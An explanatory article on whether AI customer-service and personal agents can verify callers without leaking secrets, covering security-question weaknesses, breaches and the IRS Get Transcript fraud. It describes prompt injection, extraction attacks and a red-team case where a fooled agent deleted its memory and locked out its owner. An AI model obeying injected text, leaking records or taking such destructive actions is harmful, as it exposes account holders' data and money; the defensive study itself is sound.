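# Can AI agents authenticate the people they serve without leaking secrets?

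## What is an AI agent doing when it checks who is calling?

Authentication means checking that a person is who they claim to be. Banks, phone companies and employers have long done this over the phone by asking for facts such as a date of birth or the name of a first pet. Some now use an AI agent to ask these questions. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can hold a conversation and take actions such as looking up an account or moving money. Banks already use voice agents for authentication and balance enquiries, according to Li, Chen and Wei's *Aegis* (2026), a study that attacked such agents in simulation. A *verifying agent* is an agent that must authenticate a person before it discloses data or acts for them.

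Suppose a woman calls her bank and an AI agent answers. She gives her name as Dana Whitlock and asks for her checking account balance. The agent says it has to confirm her identity first, and asks for the phone number on the account and the name of her first pet. She gives a number and says "Biscuit". The bank's software finds that both answers match its records, and the agent tells her the balance is $2,310.

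The bank has established only that someone on the line knows a phone number and a word. That person is the *caller*, which here means anyone who contacts an agent by voice, chat or email and whose identity the agent has not yet established. The *account holder* is Dana Whitlock, who owns the money. The caller is probably Dana. If not, the bank has let an impostor through, which is a *false acceptance*. If the real Dana had forgotten which pet she once named and the agent had turned her away, that would have been a *false rejection*.

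### Identification, authentication, authorisation

The call combined three questions that are easy to confuse: who the caller claims to be, whether that claim is true, and what the caller is allowed to do.

Identification means finding the record of the person the caller claims to be. This does not prove the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the identity rules for federal services, separates identification from verification. Its entry for *Knowledge-Based Verification (KBV)* excludes collecting personal details merely to work out which person is meant.

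The same fact can be used to find an account or to help prove who is calling. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for voice agents, includes a simulated bank agent that asks for the last four digits of a card to find the account, then checks the caller's identity by asking for a name and either the address or the phone number on file. In the follow-up, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), the agent answers a utility's billing line and counts the last four digits of a card towards proof of identity. A caller who learns the digits from a company that uses them only to find accounts can therefore use them to help prove an identity at another company.

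Authorisation, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as the decision to grant access, comes after authentication. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with emotional customers, includes a simulated bank with a written policy for that decision. Once the agent has authenticated a customer, it may discuss that customer's accounts and move money between them. It must refuse any request about anyone else, and it may help only one customer per conversation. So even after authenticating Dana, the agent must refuse if she asks for her brother's balance.

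### Why the bank needs to keep the answer

When the agent asks for Biscuit, it is using *knowledge-based authentication*, or KBA, which means asking for facts that the account holder is supposed to know and other people are not. The US Department of Energy's *Knowledge Based Authentication* defines the term to include both information arranged with the person in advance and questions generated from wider records, such as previous addresses. *Static* questions have answers that the account holder chose in advance, while *dynamic* questions are built from records, such as a credit file.

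To check who is calling, an AI agent needs something to compare the caller's answer with. A service that checks passwords can do this without keeping the passwords themselves. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires it to store a salted hash instead, which is the output of a one-way function applied to the password and a random value. When someone logs in, the service runs the same function on what they typed and compares the outputs. A thief who steals the stored hashes has to guess each password and test the guess.

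Hashing works for passwords because they must match exactly, but people may word the answer to a security question differently each time. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, which explains why an earlier edition dropped security questions, gives the example of a school that one person might recall as "Central High", "Central High School" or "Central HS". Each version has a different hash, and comparing the hashes does not reveal that the answers are similar, so organisations often store the answers in readable form. A language model is very good at recognising that all three names mean the same school, which makes it tempting to give the model the stored answer and let it judge whether the caller's answer matches.

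NIST no longer accepts knowledge-based authentication (KBA). The main volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recognises three kinds of evidence: something you know, something you have and something you are. KBA resembles the first, but NIST does not consider it an acceptable secret for digital authentication. The older explanation was that the information is often "private but not secret". NIST writes for federal agencies, though, and the banks and utilities that researchers simulated in 2026 still ask for birth dates, postal codes and details about pets.

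### Inside the call

A language model takes in text, or audio in newer voice systems, and writes a continuation. Its *context* is everything it can read when it writes a reply. It cannot open a database, but it can write a *tool call*, which is a request to ordinary software. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the model names the tool and supplies the inputs, the operator's code does the work, and the result goes back to the model. Li and colleagues print the full instructions of their simulated bank agent, and with that setup the call from Dana Whitlock would go as follows.

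1. Before she speaks, the bank's software places the *system prompt* in the context. These are the operator's standing instructions. They list the available tools and require the model to authenticate a customer before it looks anything up.
2. Her request for a balance enters the context. The model finds no sign of a completed check there, so it writes a reply asking for her phone number and security answer.
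3. She answers. The model writes a tool call that contains the number and the word "Biscuit".
4. The bank's software looks up the record for that phone number and compares the answers. On a match it returns a session token, a temporary pass for the rest of the call. Otherwise it returns a failure and a count of failures so far.
5. The model makes a second tool call, for the balance, and includes the token. The software sends back the figure, which is now in the context too.
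6. The model writes the sentence that the caller hears.

The context holds the bank's rules, the caller's words and the bank's data together. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents under attack, stresses that a model receives both instructions and data as strings of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A sentence's form doesn't prove that it came from the bank. This makes *prompt injection* possible, where an attacker writes text meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. A caller who says the bank has waived the check today is trying a crude version of this.

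### Where the comparison happens

In the steps above, the model never receives the stored answer. It sends off the caller's answer to be checked and gets back a pass or fail. Many agents work differently.

In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, the bank agent itself compares the caller's details with the customer's record. Its instructions are to call the tools that read the record, then check that the caller can give any two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. A name or user ID alone is not enough. The instructions also forbid the agent to leak anything about the customer before the check is complete. But the record is already in the model's context by then, so only the model's compliance with that instruction keeps it from an unverified caller. How well models keep such secrets has to be tested by experiment. *FraudBench* (2026), which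 reuses this simulated bank to test agents against fraudsters, calls identity verification "the single most important lever", because account takeover and the misuse of stolen personal data both depend on it.

The utility agent in *VAmoS Part Deux* collects an account number, a full name and one further detail from the caller, and a separate verification tool checks whether they match the account. If the check fails, the tool returns the number of attempts left, but no account data and no hint about which detail was wrong. None of the account tools work until the check succeeds. After that, they act only on the verified account, even if the model supplies a different account number, so a caller who has honestly authenticated cannot persuade the model to open someone else's account.

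This division predates language models. In NIST's model of a login, a *verifier* checks the proof and passes a positive result to the service, which then opens the session without needing to see the secret. Li and colleagues built some agents that could read raw records directly and others that could only query them. In their tests, impostors got through the identity check under only one of the two designs.

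Separate software can keep facts from the model, but *VAmoS Part Deux* points out that the model can still make them up, for instance by telling a caller that the postal code was the problem. It also matters whether the software enforces a rule or the prompt only states it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the software locks further verification after three failures. In *Aegis*, the prompt tells the model to end the conversation after two, which works only if the model follows the instruction.

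The software can also check whether the caller has a particular phone, rather than what they know. In *Agent WARPP* (2025), a paper on keeping agents to fixed procedures, a financial agent has a *one-time code* texted to the caller's phone, and a tool checks the code that the caller reads back. The code works only once and expires quickly. But the agent first asks the caller for a phone number, and an impostor could give their own, so the check is useful only if the software requires the number already on file.

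### What an attacker wants, and what they start with

An attacker's obvious aim is to pass as the account holder. Li and colleagues call this authentication bypass and give the example of an attacker who guesses a birth date or some digits of a social security number and then moves money. An attacker might also get the agent to skip the check, which would leave Dana's account just as exposed.

Other attackers try to get data without passing the identity check. An *extraction attack* tries to make a model reveal what it can read or has memorised, and the request need not look like an attack. One agent studied by Shapira and colleagues refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything, including the number. An agent that volunteers nothing may still serve as an *oracle*, a system whose answers, even just yes or no,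 let an attacker test guesses about a secret. Even a small disclosure can be useful, because an address confirmed by a shop's agent may be one of the two details that a bank's agent later asks for.

The attacker's remaining aim is to lock the account holder out. An attacker who knows Dana's phone number can deliberately give wrong answers until the system stops accepting any. If the failures count against her account and not just that call, she has to go through *account recovery*, the process for restoring access when someone has lost their usual means of authentication. Recovery is often another identity check, and possibly a weaker one. *VAmoS Part Deux* still allows transfers to a human after a lock, which helps Dana but also lets the attacker try to persuade that person.

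Attackers usually know something about the person they are impersonating. Some facts are public, like a home address or a maiden name in a wedding announcement. A former husband knows the pet's name. Criminals have records from data breaches. When the previous edition of the guidelines was in force, NIST's David Temoshok told the trade outlet PYMNTS that breaches had left the facts behind knowledge questions "pretty much publicly available". How often guessing alone works depends on the question, and some answers are very easy to guess.

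Attackers can also keep trying, or have software do it for them. Li and colleagues automated the attacker with a second language model, which played an impatient customer, a confused elderly person or a supposed insider, and adjusted its approach after each reply. A limit of two tries per call still gives someone who calls fifty times a hundred tries. NIST therefore requires a limit on failed attempts against the *account*, and does not let a fresh one-time code reset the count. But a stricter limit also makes it easier to lock Dana out on purpose, so no setting solves both problems.

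### One company's customers, or one owner

The agent described so far belongs to a company. It serves thousands of people it has never dealt with, and it can check them only against what the company recorded when they signed up. Its typical mistake is showing one customer's data to another. Access rules can limit the damage, because no call needs access to more than one account.

A *personal agent* works for one person. It may read its owner's mail, keep files and run commands. It has to recognise only that owner among everyone who writes to it, but it often has no enrolment record or verification tool. Shapira and colleagues set up such agents with email accounts and access to a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already been refusing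 this person, it noticed that the user ID was still the same and refused again. In a new private channel, with no history to go on, it accepted the name. In that same conversation, it deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access, which locked the owner out.

The study looked for failures and did not measure how often they happen. The agent failed because its instructions said who the owner was but gave it no reliable way to check. Adding the owner's permanent user ID to those instructions would have helped on that chat service, but not with an email or a phone call. The harm also depends on which agent is fooled. A bank's agent would expose Dana's account, while her personal agent could expose her mailbox, including anything her bank has sent her.

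### The answer is worth stealing too

To check a caller by asking questions, some part of the system has to hold the answers, and an impostor needs those same answers. If an attacker gets the agent to reveal that Dana's first pet was called Biscuit, they can call again and pass. They can also try the answer elsewhere, since NIST notes that security questions encourage people to give the same answers on many sites. The name of Dana's first pet will never change, so an attacker can keep trying it long after a stolen one-time code would have expired.

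In the *τ-Knowledge* bank, the details that prove who the caller is (birth date, email, phone number, address) are the same personal data that the agent must not leak. The agent needs access to them, or to something that has access, to do its job. Moving the comparison into separate software keeps the model from reading these details, but the software still has to store them, and the agent still has to tell the caller whether they passed.

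## How easily can personal questions be guessed or forgotten?

Dana Whitlock's bank let a caller in because the caller said "Biscuit". The more people who could have given that answer, the less it proves, and it is useless if Dana has forgotten it by the time she calls. Since 1990, researchers have measured how often people guess or forget such answers, mostly on websites that ask personal questions when someone has lost a password. Banks ask much the same questions. In *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication*, Rabkin (2008) collected the questions of eleven financial institutions, six of which asked for the name of a first pet.

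An attacker trying to answer for Dana could be either targeted or trawling, in the terms of *What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, Just and Matthews, 2010). A *targeted* attacker wants a particular person's account and may know or research that person. A *trawling* attacker will take anyone's account, knows nothing about its owner, and tries the most popular answers on one account after another.

### People who know the account holder

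*It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used for resetting webmail passwords. Participants answered the questions, and their acquaintances tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their webmail password guessed 17% of the answers. According to a press account, *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*, the study involved 130 people, and acquaintances whom the participants did trust guessed 28%.

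The researchers also tried guessing without knowing the person, using the other participants' most popular answers, and got 13% of answers right within five attempts. So knowing somebody gave surprisingly little advantage over knowing what people in general say. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that part of that 13% came from the participants living in the same area, and a more scattered group's answers would have been harder to guess.

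Earlier results had looked better for personal questions. Moshe Zviran and William Haga introduced them to the research literature in 1990 as "cognitive passwords". According to *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication* (Markert, Golla and colleagues, 2019), they found that people remembered the answers better than conventional passwords and that even those close to them guessed poorly. But in the pair's 1991 experiment, which Rabkin describes, romantic partners got 38% of the answers right with one guess each, about half the account holders' own rate. *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication* (2017) reports similar results from a survey of 86 undergraduates at Massey University, with 80% recall for personal facts and a guessing rate of 39.5%.

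Rabkin expected account holders to fare worse if the 1991 experiment were repeated, because a partner can now look things up online and most banks allow more than one try.

### Strangers who try the most common answers

A trawling attacker needs no information about Dana at all. Suppose a bank allows *k* guesses before it locks an account. The attacker's best plan is to try the *k* most common answers, and the chance of success is the sum of their shares:

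success rate after *k* guesses = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Here p₁ is the proportion of people who give the most common answer, p₂ the proportion who give the next most common, and so on. Bonneau, Just and Matthews give an example in which a third of people share the top answer and one eighteenth give each of the next three. An attacker who tries these four answers succeeds half the time, because 1/3 + 3/18 = 1/2. A question with eight equally common answers would be just as secure against four guesses. The number of rarer answers after the fourth makes no difference, because the attacker never tries them.

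Security engineers often describe the strength of a secret by its entropy, a measure of average uncertainty in bits. A secret drawn evenly from 2ⁿ possibilities has *n* bits. Entropy is misleading for personal questions because rare answers raise the average but protect only the people who gave them. If half of a bank's customers answer "pizza" and the other half are spread evenly over about a million other answers, the entropy is 11 bits, the same as for a code picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Yet a guess of "pizza" is right half the time, while a guess at the code is right once in 2,048 tries.

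Entropy also doesn't match how a bank checks answers. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions you would need if each one could cover any part of the list, such as whether the name comes before M, but a bank accepts or rejects one complete answer at a time.

Real names are also easier to guess than their entropy suggests. Bonneau, Just and Matthews gathered census tables, pet registers, school lists and the names on 269 million public Facebook profiles. American surnames have an entropy of 14.9 bits, equivalent to an even choice among some 30,000 names. With three guesses, an attacker facing such a choice would have about a one in 10,000 chance of success. But the three most common surnames cover about 2% of the population, so an attacker who guesses them is about 200 times more likely to succeed. In South Korea, three surnames cover almost half of the population.

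Pet names were slightly harder to guess than human names, but three guesses would still match about 3% of the pets in Los Angeles and San Francisco licence records. The most common names in those records were Lucky and Buddy, so Biscuit was a safer answer for Dana than either of them.

For nearly all of these lists, three guesses per account would open about one account in 80, or more. An attacker who tries three names on each of 100,000 accounts can expect to get into at least 1,250 of them, and no account will have more than three failed attempts. These estimates come from public statistics, and the answers people actually register may follow a different pattern.

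### What people really answered at Google

Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied the personal questions Google asked people who had lost access to their accounts. They calculated guessing rates from hundreds of millions of real answers stored by Google. According to their slides, the memory results come from about 11 million recovery claims, using data from 2013. The figures below come from *New Research*, a summary by two of the researchers, Bursztein and Caron (2015), except for the frequent-flyer number, which comes from a digest of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*.

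| Question | Users | Guesses | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent-flyer number | English-speaking | 1 | 4.2% |
| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | nearly 24% |
| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |
| Favourite food | Korean-speaking | 10 | 43% |

When English speakers were asked for their favourite food as a security question, the most common answer was pizza. Limiting failed attempts, the usual defence against guessing, doesn't help when the first guess is right. How easily an answer can be guessed also varies greatly between groups of people. Where many people share a few family names or come from a few cities, a question about either has few likely answers, even if it seems reasonable elsewhere.

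To exploit this weakness, an attacker needs to know which answers are popular, and can find out cheaply. The researchers paid $100 to ask 1,000 people online for their favourite food and their father's middle name, and had the answers in less than a day. Guesses based on those answers worked very well against Google's users.

Overall, the questions were much weaker than the passwords people choose for themselves, and even weaker than the 2010 estimates based on public name statistics had suggested. *Analyzing 4 Million Real-World Personal Knowledge Questions* (Golla and Dürmuth, 2015) confirmed Google's findings using 3.9 million answers leaked from a dating site, which had stored them in readable form.

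### How many people forget

People often forget their answers to personal questions, even though the usual argument for these questions is that nobody has to memorise anything, because Dana already knows her pet's name. Participants in the study by Schechter and colleagues forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. At Google, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not produce their answer when they needed it. At that rate, a bank's agent would turn away two in every five genuine customers.

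Six months is also a fairly short time over which to test recall. According to Markert and colleagues, half of the people who started a reset at Google did so more than about 330 days after giving their answer. Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea* reports that 74% of Google users succeeded with the favourite food question after one month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year. Tastes change, and a person may have had several favourites to begin with.

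Users remembered names and places better than numbers. More than 79% could give their city of birth, and about three quarters could give their father's middle name. Only 55% could give their first phone number, 22% their library card number, and 9% their frequent-flyer number.

Some people remember their answer but word it differently. The test site that Markert and colleagues built ignored capitalization, spaces and special characters, and allowed one wrong letter. A more lenient check, such as one done by a language model, would also accept more of an impostor's guesses. Lenient checks don't help people who have forgotten the answer itself, such as which teacher they named.

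At Google, 81% of people who used a code sent by text message got back into their accounts, as did 75% of those who used email. Personal questions worked less often, for 61% of people answering in English in the United States and 44% of those answering in French in France.

Markert and colleagues point out that Google's comparison doesn't account for how long people had gone between opening the account and losing access. Google also offered questions only as a last resort, when text messages and email had failed, so the people who faced them may have been harder to help, and the size of the gap may partly reflect this. Markert and colleagues designed an experiment that assigned participants to a method in rotation and called them back after up to 18 months. In the finished study, Dürmuth, Stobert and colleagues (2024), *A Comparative Long-Term Study of Fallback Authentication Schemes*, participants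 again reset their accounts successfully less often with personal questions than with email or text messages.

### Why not choose better questions?

Some personal questions have answers that are hard to guess, but people avoid these questions or forget the answers, as Schechter and colleagues concluded in a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Study*. Google also found that people were least likely to recall their answers to the potentially safest questions.

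Rabkin's survey of more than 200 bank questions suggests why. He sorted them by whether people would remember the answer and whether an attacker who knew the customer's name could find it. Such an attacker could find the answers to slightly over 70% of the memorable questions, compared with 25% of the others. These percentages are rough because they rest on his own judgement. Memorable answers are easier to find because people remember the facts that come up often in their lives, and those are the facts they mention to friends, put on a CV or post online. A fact that Dana has never told anyone would be safer, but she is unlikely to want to share it with her bank.

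Questions that customers write themselves may still be easy to guess and hard to answer correctly. In *Personal choice and challenge questions*, Just and Aspinall (2009) had a large group of students write their own. Many of the students probably chose questions with easily guessed answers, though they believed a stranger could not answer them. They also made mistakes in their own answers more often than a working system could accept.

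A service could instead refuse popular answers when people sign up. Bonneau, Just and Matthews calculated that, for surnames, if the service rejects 10% of all answers, concentrating on the most common, an attacker's chance of success with three guesses falls to about a twelfth of what it was. But the service would have to turn down "Smith" 94% of the time, so almost everyone whose mother's maiden name is Smith would need to answer a different question, perhaps one whose answer they remember less well.

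People could also lie when they answer. If Dana says her first pet was called Carburettor, neither her former husband nor a list of pet names will help an attacker. In a small survey by Rabkin, 38% of 46 users said they always answered truthfully, and 13% said they usually did not. Most respondents knew computers well, so the general public may behave differently.

False answers made Google's personal questions easier to guess. Everyone's frequent-flyer number is different, so guessing a real one on the first try should be almost impossible, but a single guess succeeded 4.2% of the time because many people had made up the same numbers. In their abstract, Bonneau and colleagues report that 37% of users who admitted to giving false answers did so to make them harder to guess. Bursztein and Caron instead give 37% as the share of people who answer falsely for that reason, so it is unclear how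 common the habit is. It is clearer that people disguise their answers in predictable ways.

People also forget the false answers they invent. Some of the "phone numbers" in Google's data were the wrong length for an American phone number, and Bonneau and colleagues found that people recalled these poorly. An invented answer is in effect another password, which its owner never practises, may not need for a year, and often has to recall just after forgetting a password.

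### Do two questions solve the problem?

Asking for more than one fact makes guessing harder. Just and Aspinall found a marked improvement for most of their students. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* asks for two details out of four. Google never asked more than one question in a recovery, but Bursztein and Caron calculated what would happen if it asked the two questions that people remembered best.

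| | City of birth | Father's middle name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with ten guesses | 6.9% | 14.6% | 1% |
| Account holder | just over 79% | 74% | 59% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The attacker's chance of success is 0.069 × 0.146 = 0.010. The account holder's is 0.79 × 0.74 = 0.585, or 59% if the first figure is not rounded down to 79%. Adding the second question to the city question cuts the attacker's chance to about a seventh, but it also roughly doubles the share of genuine users who fail, from 21% to 41%.

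Multiplying like this is correct only if the two answers are independent, meaning that getting one right tells you nothing about the chance of getting the other right. The general rule is:

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given that the first was right)

For a stranger guessing from lists of common answers, treating the answers to different questions as independent is a fair approximation, although names and places are correlated. In the Facebook data, identifying someone's ethnicity from one part of their name made the other part about twice as easy to guess. Similarly, a stranger who guesses the right birthplace learns something about which middle names to try.

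The assumption fails for an attacker who has a file on Dana from a data breach or public records. A file that gives her birthplace may well give her father's full name too. Once such an attacker has answered the first question, the chance of answering the second is close to 100%, so the extra question adds almost no protection. In 2008 someone broke into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering its security questions, which included her date of birth and where she had met her husband. Both facts were public.

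In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries 100 accounts, using complete files on five of the owners and guessing the answers for the rest. With two questions, the attacker gets into those five accounts and about one more by guessing. A third question as hard to guess as the father's middle name would nearly eliminate the lucky guess, but the attacker would still get into the other five. Each added question also locks out more genuine customers.

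The 59% for account holders also depends on people remembering or forgetting each answer independently. Someone who made up one answer probably made up the other and may forget both, which would leave more people who remember both. The two recall rates alone are compatible with anything from 53% to 74%, so considerably fewer honest users could fail than Google's example suggests.

The attacker's 1% chance is based on ten guesses at each question separately. If the bank checks both answers together and reports only that at least one is wrong, ten attempts cover ten of the hundred possible pairs, and a stranger's chance falls below 1%. The utility's software in *VAmoS Part Deux* already works this way, without making it harder for honest callers. But an attacker with the file still gets both answers right on the first try.

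### The case for asking anyway

*We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), a study of how services restore access when people lose a second means of logging in, describes personal questions as still popular for account recovery. Organisations keep using them despite their weaknesses mainly because they cost little. A bank already has Dana's birth date and address, so it can ask for them the first time she calls, without enrolling her in anything or sending her a device. She can also answer from a borrowed phone, whereas a code sent by text message is no use if she doesn't have her own phone within reach.

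Personal questions do stop some people. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, untrusted acquaintances failed to guess 83% of the answers. Rabkin thought even social security numbers, which criminals trade in bulk, would probably stop a curious acquaintance. When Google later measured login challenges, it found that knowledge questions blocked most automated break-ins but few attacks that began with phishing, where criminals trick people into handing over their details.

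Rabkin also noted in 2008 that nobody had publicised a large attack on online banking through these questions, but he didn't take this as proof that they worked. Phishing may have been more profitable, and banks had other ways to spot a suspicious transfer after someone got in. This matters when copying a bank's practice into an AI agent, since the questions may have looked adequate because later fraud checks caught what they missed.

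The protection needed also depends on what a correct answer unlocks. According to *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication*, the Google researchers accepted that questions could still be useful where the risk was low. Google kept them for when text messages and backup email had failed, and required other evidence before returning an account.

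## What have data breaches done to security questions?

A second security question adds almost no protection against an attacker who already has a file of Dana Whitlock's personal information. Companies have lost so much personal data that such files are now easy to get, and a stolen fact is much harder to replace than a stolen password.

Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must make users change a password when it has evidence that the password is compromised, and must reject new passwords that appear on a list of known stolen ones. But Dana can't change her birth date, her mother's maiden name or the street where she lived in 2009. If a breach at a shop exposes her birth date, her bank, her phone company and the tax authority will keep asking for it, and they may never hear about the breach.

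### Answers in public records

Some answers to security questions were public long before the big breaches. Access Genealogy's *Texas, U.S., Birth Index, 1903-1997* describes an index of more than 15 million births, made for people researching their family history. The index lists each child's full name, sex, birth date and county of birth, and sometimes both parents' names.

Finding a mother's maiden name, which banks have long used as a security question, may take a second set of records. A marriage record shows the bride's surname before the wedding, so an attacker can look for couples where the groom had the target's surname and the wedding took place nearby in the years before the target's birth. If the surname is unusual, there may be only one such couple. Virgil Griffith and Markus Jakobsson automated this kind of matching in *Messin' with Texas* (2005) and could work out the mother's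 maiden name with certainty for a large number of Texans.

It is harder for someone called Smith, or someone whose parents married in another state. The records also contain mistakes, and some entries in the Texas index have the mother's name where the father's should be.

### Questions made from a credit file

The answers to dynamic KBA questions were supposed to be harder for an impostor to research. These are often called "out of wallet" questions because a stolen wallet won't contain the answers. *Data Protection* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how agencies used them. A credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts, supplied questions drawn from the applicant's credit file. If the applicant answered correctly, the agency treated their identity as verified.

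Dana's lender and the credit bureau know what is in her file, and so does anyone who has stolen the data from them, but the method relies on only Dana knowing it. She may not remember what she pays each month for her car.

### How impostors got into American tax records

In January 2014 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) launched Get Transcript, a web service that let people view and download their past tax information. Its commissioner described the identity check to a Senate committee the following year (Koskinen (2015), in *Written Testimony of Commissioner Koskinen on Unauthorized Attempts to Access Taxpayer Data*):

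1. The applicant entered personal details, including a social security number, date of birth, tax filing status and home address, along with an email address.
2. The IRS emailed a confirmation code to that address, and the applicant typed it in.
3. The applicant answered several out-of-wallet questions, such as the amount of their monthly mortgage or car payment.

The code proved only that the applicant could read the email account they had just named. All the other checks relied on what the applicant knew. The security news site Krebs on Security (2015) reported that the credit bureau Equifax supplied four multiple-choice questions about topics such as previous addresses and the amounts and dates of loans.

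Criminals passed this check on a large scale. The IRS's official auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016) that the agency first identified 224,688 attempts from twelve suspicious email domains.

| Part of the check | Attempts | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 224,688 | 151,943 | 68% |
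| Out-of-wallet questions | 151,943 | 124,870 | 82% |
| Both | 224,688 | 124,870 | 56% |

Random guessing can't explain an 82% pass rate. If each of the four questions had five options, a guesser would get them all right once in 625 tries on average. According to Koskinen, the impostors already had the answers from sources outside the IRS.

Some of the activity in the logs was easy to spot, although Koskinen called the attempts "complex and sophisticated". The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016) reports that one user tried to authenticate 902 times within 24 hours in July 2014, and that 28 email addresses had each been used on more than 1,000 taxpayers' accounts. Nobody was monitoring the logs properly. IRS staff discovered the problem in May 2015, after many confirmation emails bounced,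 and at first they thought someone was trying to overload the site. They took the service offline on 21 May.

The IRS (2015) initially said that criminals had got into about 100,000 accounts. By September 2016, its estimate of the number of accounts potentially accessed without authorisation had risen to 724,000. Some of this access may have been legitimate, because relatives or a tax preparer can use one email address for several people.

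The thieves wanted the transcripts because a false tax return is more convincing when it resembles the previous year's. The IRS linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent returns to the incident. It stopped about 189,400 of them, which claimed $1.55 billion, but paid out $490 million on the other 63,000. The transcripts could also contain the names and social security numbers of children, day-care providers and former spouses. Someone who passed the check as Dana could have obtained the details needed to impersonate her relatives.

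The IRS had rated the risk of Get Transcript as low. When it brought the service back in June 2016, it required a mobile phone that could receive text messages and details of a financial account. The IRS's *How to Register for Get Transcript Online Using New Authentication Process* gives the last eight digits of a credit card as an example. A thief can steal a card number too, but a bank can replace the number, and the thief would still need to receive the code sent by text. The agency also stopped people from using one email address for several accounts, and began sending taxpayers a letter when someone registered in their name.

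These changes made access harder for honest people as well. About 22% of legitimate taxpayers had failed the old check, and the IRS expected even more to fail the new one. Those who failed could still have a transcript mailed to the address on file.

### What did Equifax and National Public Data lose?

Two years after the Get Transcript attack, Equifax disclosed a data breach. In a letter urging a federal agency to stop using knowledge questions, US senator Wyden (2019) wrote that the breach exposed 145 million social security numbers and 99 million addresses. The thieves also took names and birth dates. This information was enough to answer most of the questions in the first step of the old IRS check, and perhaps a question about a previous address.

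The GAO warned that criminals could use the data stolen from Equifax to answer knowledge questions. They could answer questions about addresses, but probably not others a credit bureau might ask, such as one about a car loan. Equifax said it had found no evidence that the intruders reached its main credit-reporting databases, where it kept loan information.

In 2024 National Public Data, a company that sold background checks, confirmed a breach involving names, email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and current or past mailing addresses. Dynamic questions often ask for an old address. The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* accepts any two of four details, and two of those four are phone number and address. A thief with the breached data could pass that bank's check without knowing Dana's birth date.

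Neither company listed first pets' names among the stolen data. Thieves usually get such answers from a service that asked for them. Yahoo disclosed in 2016 that a theft affecting at least 500 million accounts had included security questions and answers, some of them unencrypted. If Dana had given Yahoo Biscuit's name as a security answer, changing her Yahoo password would not have protected her bank account.

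### When conversations with AI leak

An AI agent that talks to customers can create a new collection of personal data. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs* (2026), security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding three databases online with no password or encryption. They held 3.7 million files from 2024 to 2026, and all those he sampled referred to Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair business. Many came from an AI assistant called Samantha.

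The files included more than 2.1 million chat transcripts and more than 1.4 million audio recordings of calls, along with their transcriptions. Fowler saw names, home addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and details of repairs and deliveries. Some customers had failed to hang up, and the system had recorded them for up to four hours.

The owner closed off access the day after Fowler reported the exposure. Fowler doesn't know how long the files had been open or whether anyone else had copied them, and he reports no resulting fraud. His *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* notes that the exposure required no sophisticated attack and that some of the logs also revealed the chatbot's internal logic.

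A company may ask a security question about recent activity, such as which appliance it last repaired, on the assumption that only the customer would know. Anyone with the Sears logs could have answered it. Dana's bank could have the same problem if it records her saying "Biscuit" to its agent, because the recording would put the answer outside the database meant to protect it. Criminals could also use such recordings to clone customers' voices.

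Children's data can leak in the same way. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* describes a web console run by Bondu, a maker of AI-enabled stuffed animals. Anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 conversations, along with children's names, birth dates, family details and preferences. Bondu said it found no sign that anyone except the researchers who discovered the flaw had misused the access. If someone did copy the files, the birth dates would still be correct when those children opened their first bank accounts.

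This table matches the kinds of data from these incidents to questions that a bank or shop might ask.

| Data | Question it could answer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number | What are the last four digits? | Equifax, National Public Data |
| Birth date | When were you born? | Equifax, Bondu |
| Address | Where do you live, or where did you live before? | Equifax, National Public Data, Sears |
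| Tax transcript | What income did you report last year? | IRS |
| Repair history | What did we last repair for you? | Sears |
| Stored security answer | What was your first pet called? | Yahoo |

### Can a language model find the rest?

An attacker can also look for answers in what people post online. This used to take too long to be worthwhile for most targets, but language models make it much faster.

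In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, got up to 85% right with its first guess and about 95% within three guesses. The researchers estimated that this cost about a hundredth as much as having people do the work and took 1/240 of the time.

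These percentages measure agreement with human labellers, who had worked out the attributes from the same comments, so they don't mean that a model can find the birthplace of 85% of people. Many people have never written anything that reveals where they were born. Still, a model can pick up unintended clues, such as a remark about a local holiday. Place of birth is a common security question, unlike occupation.

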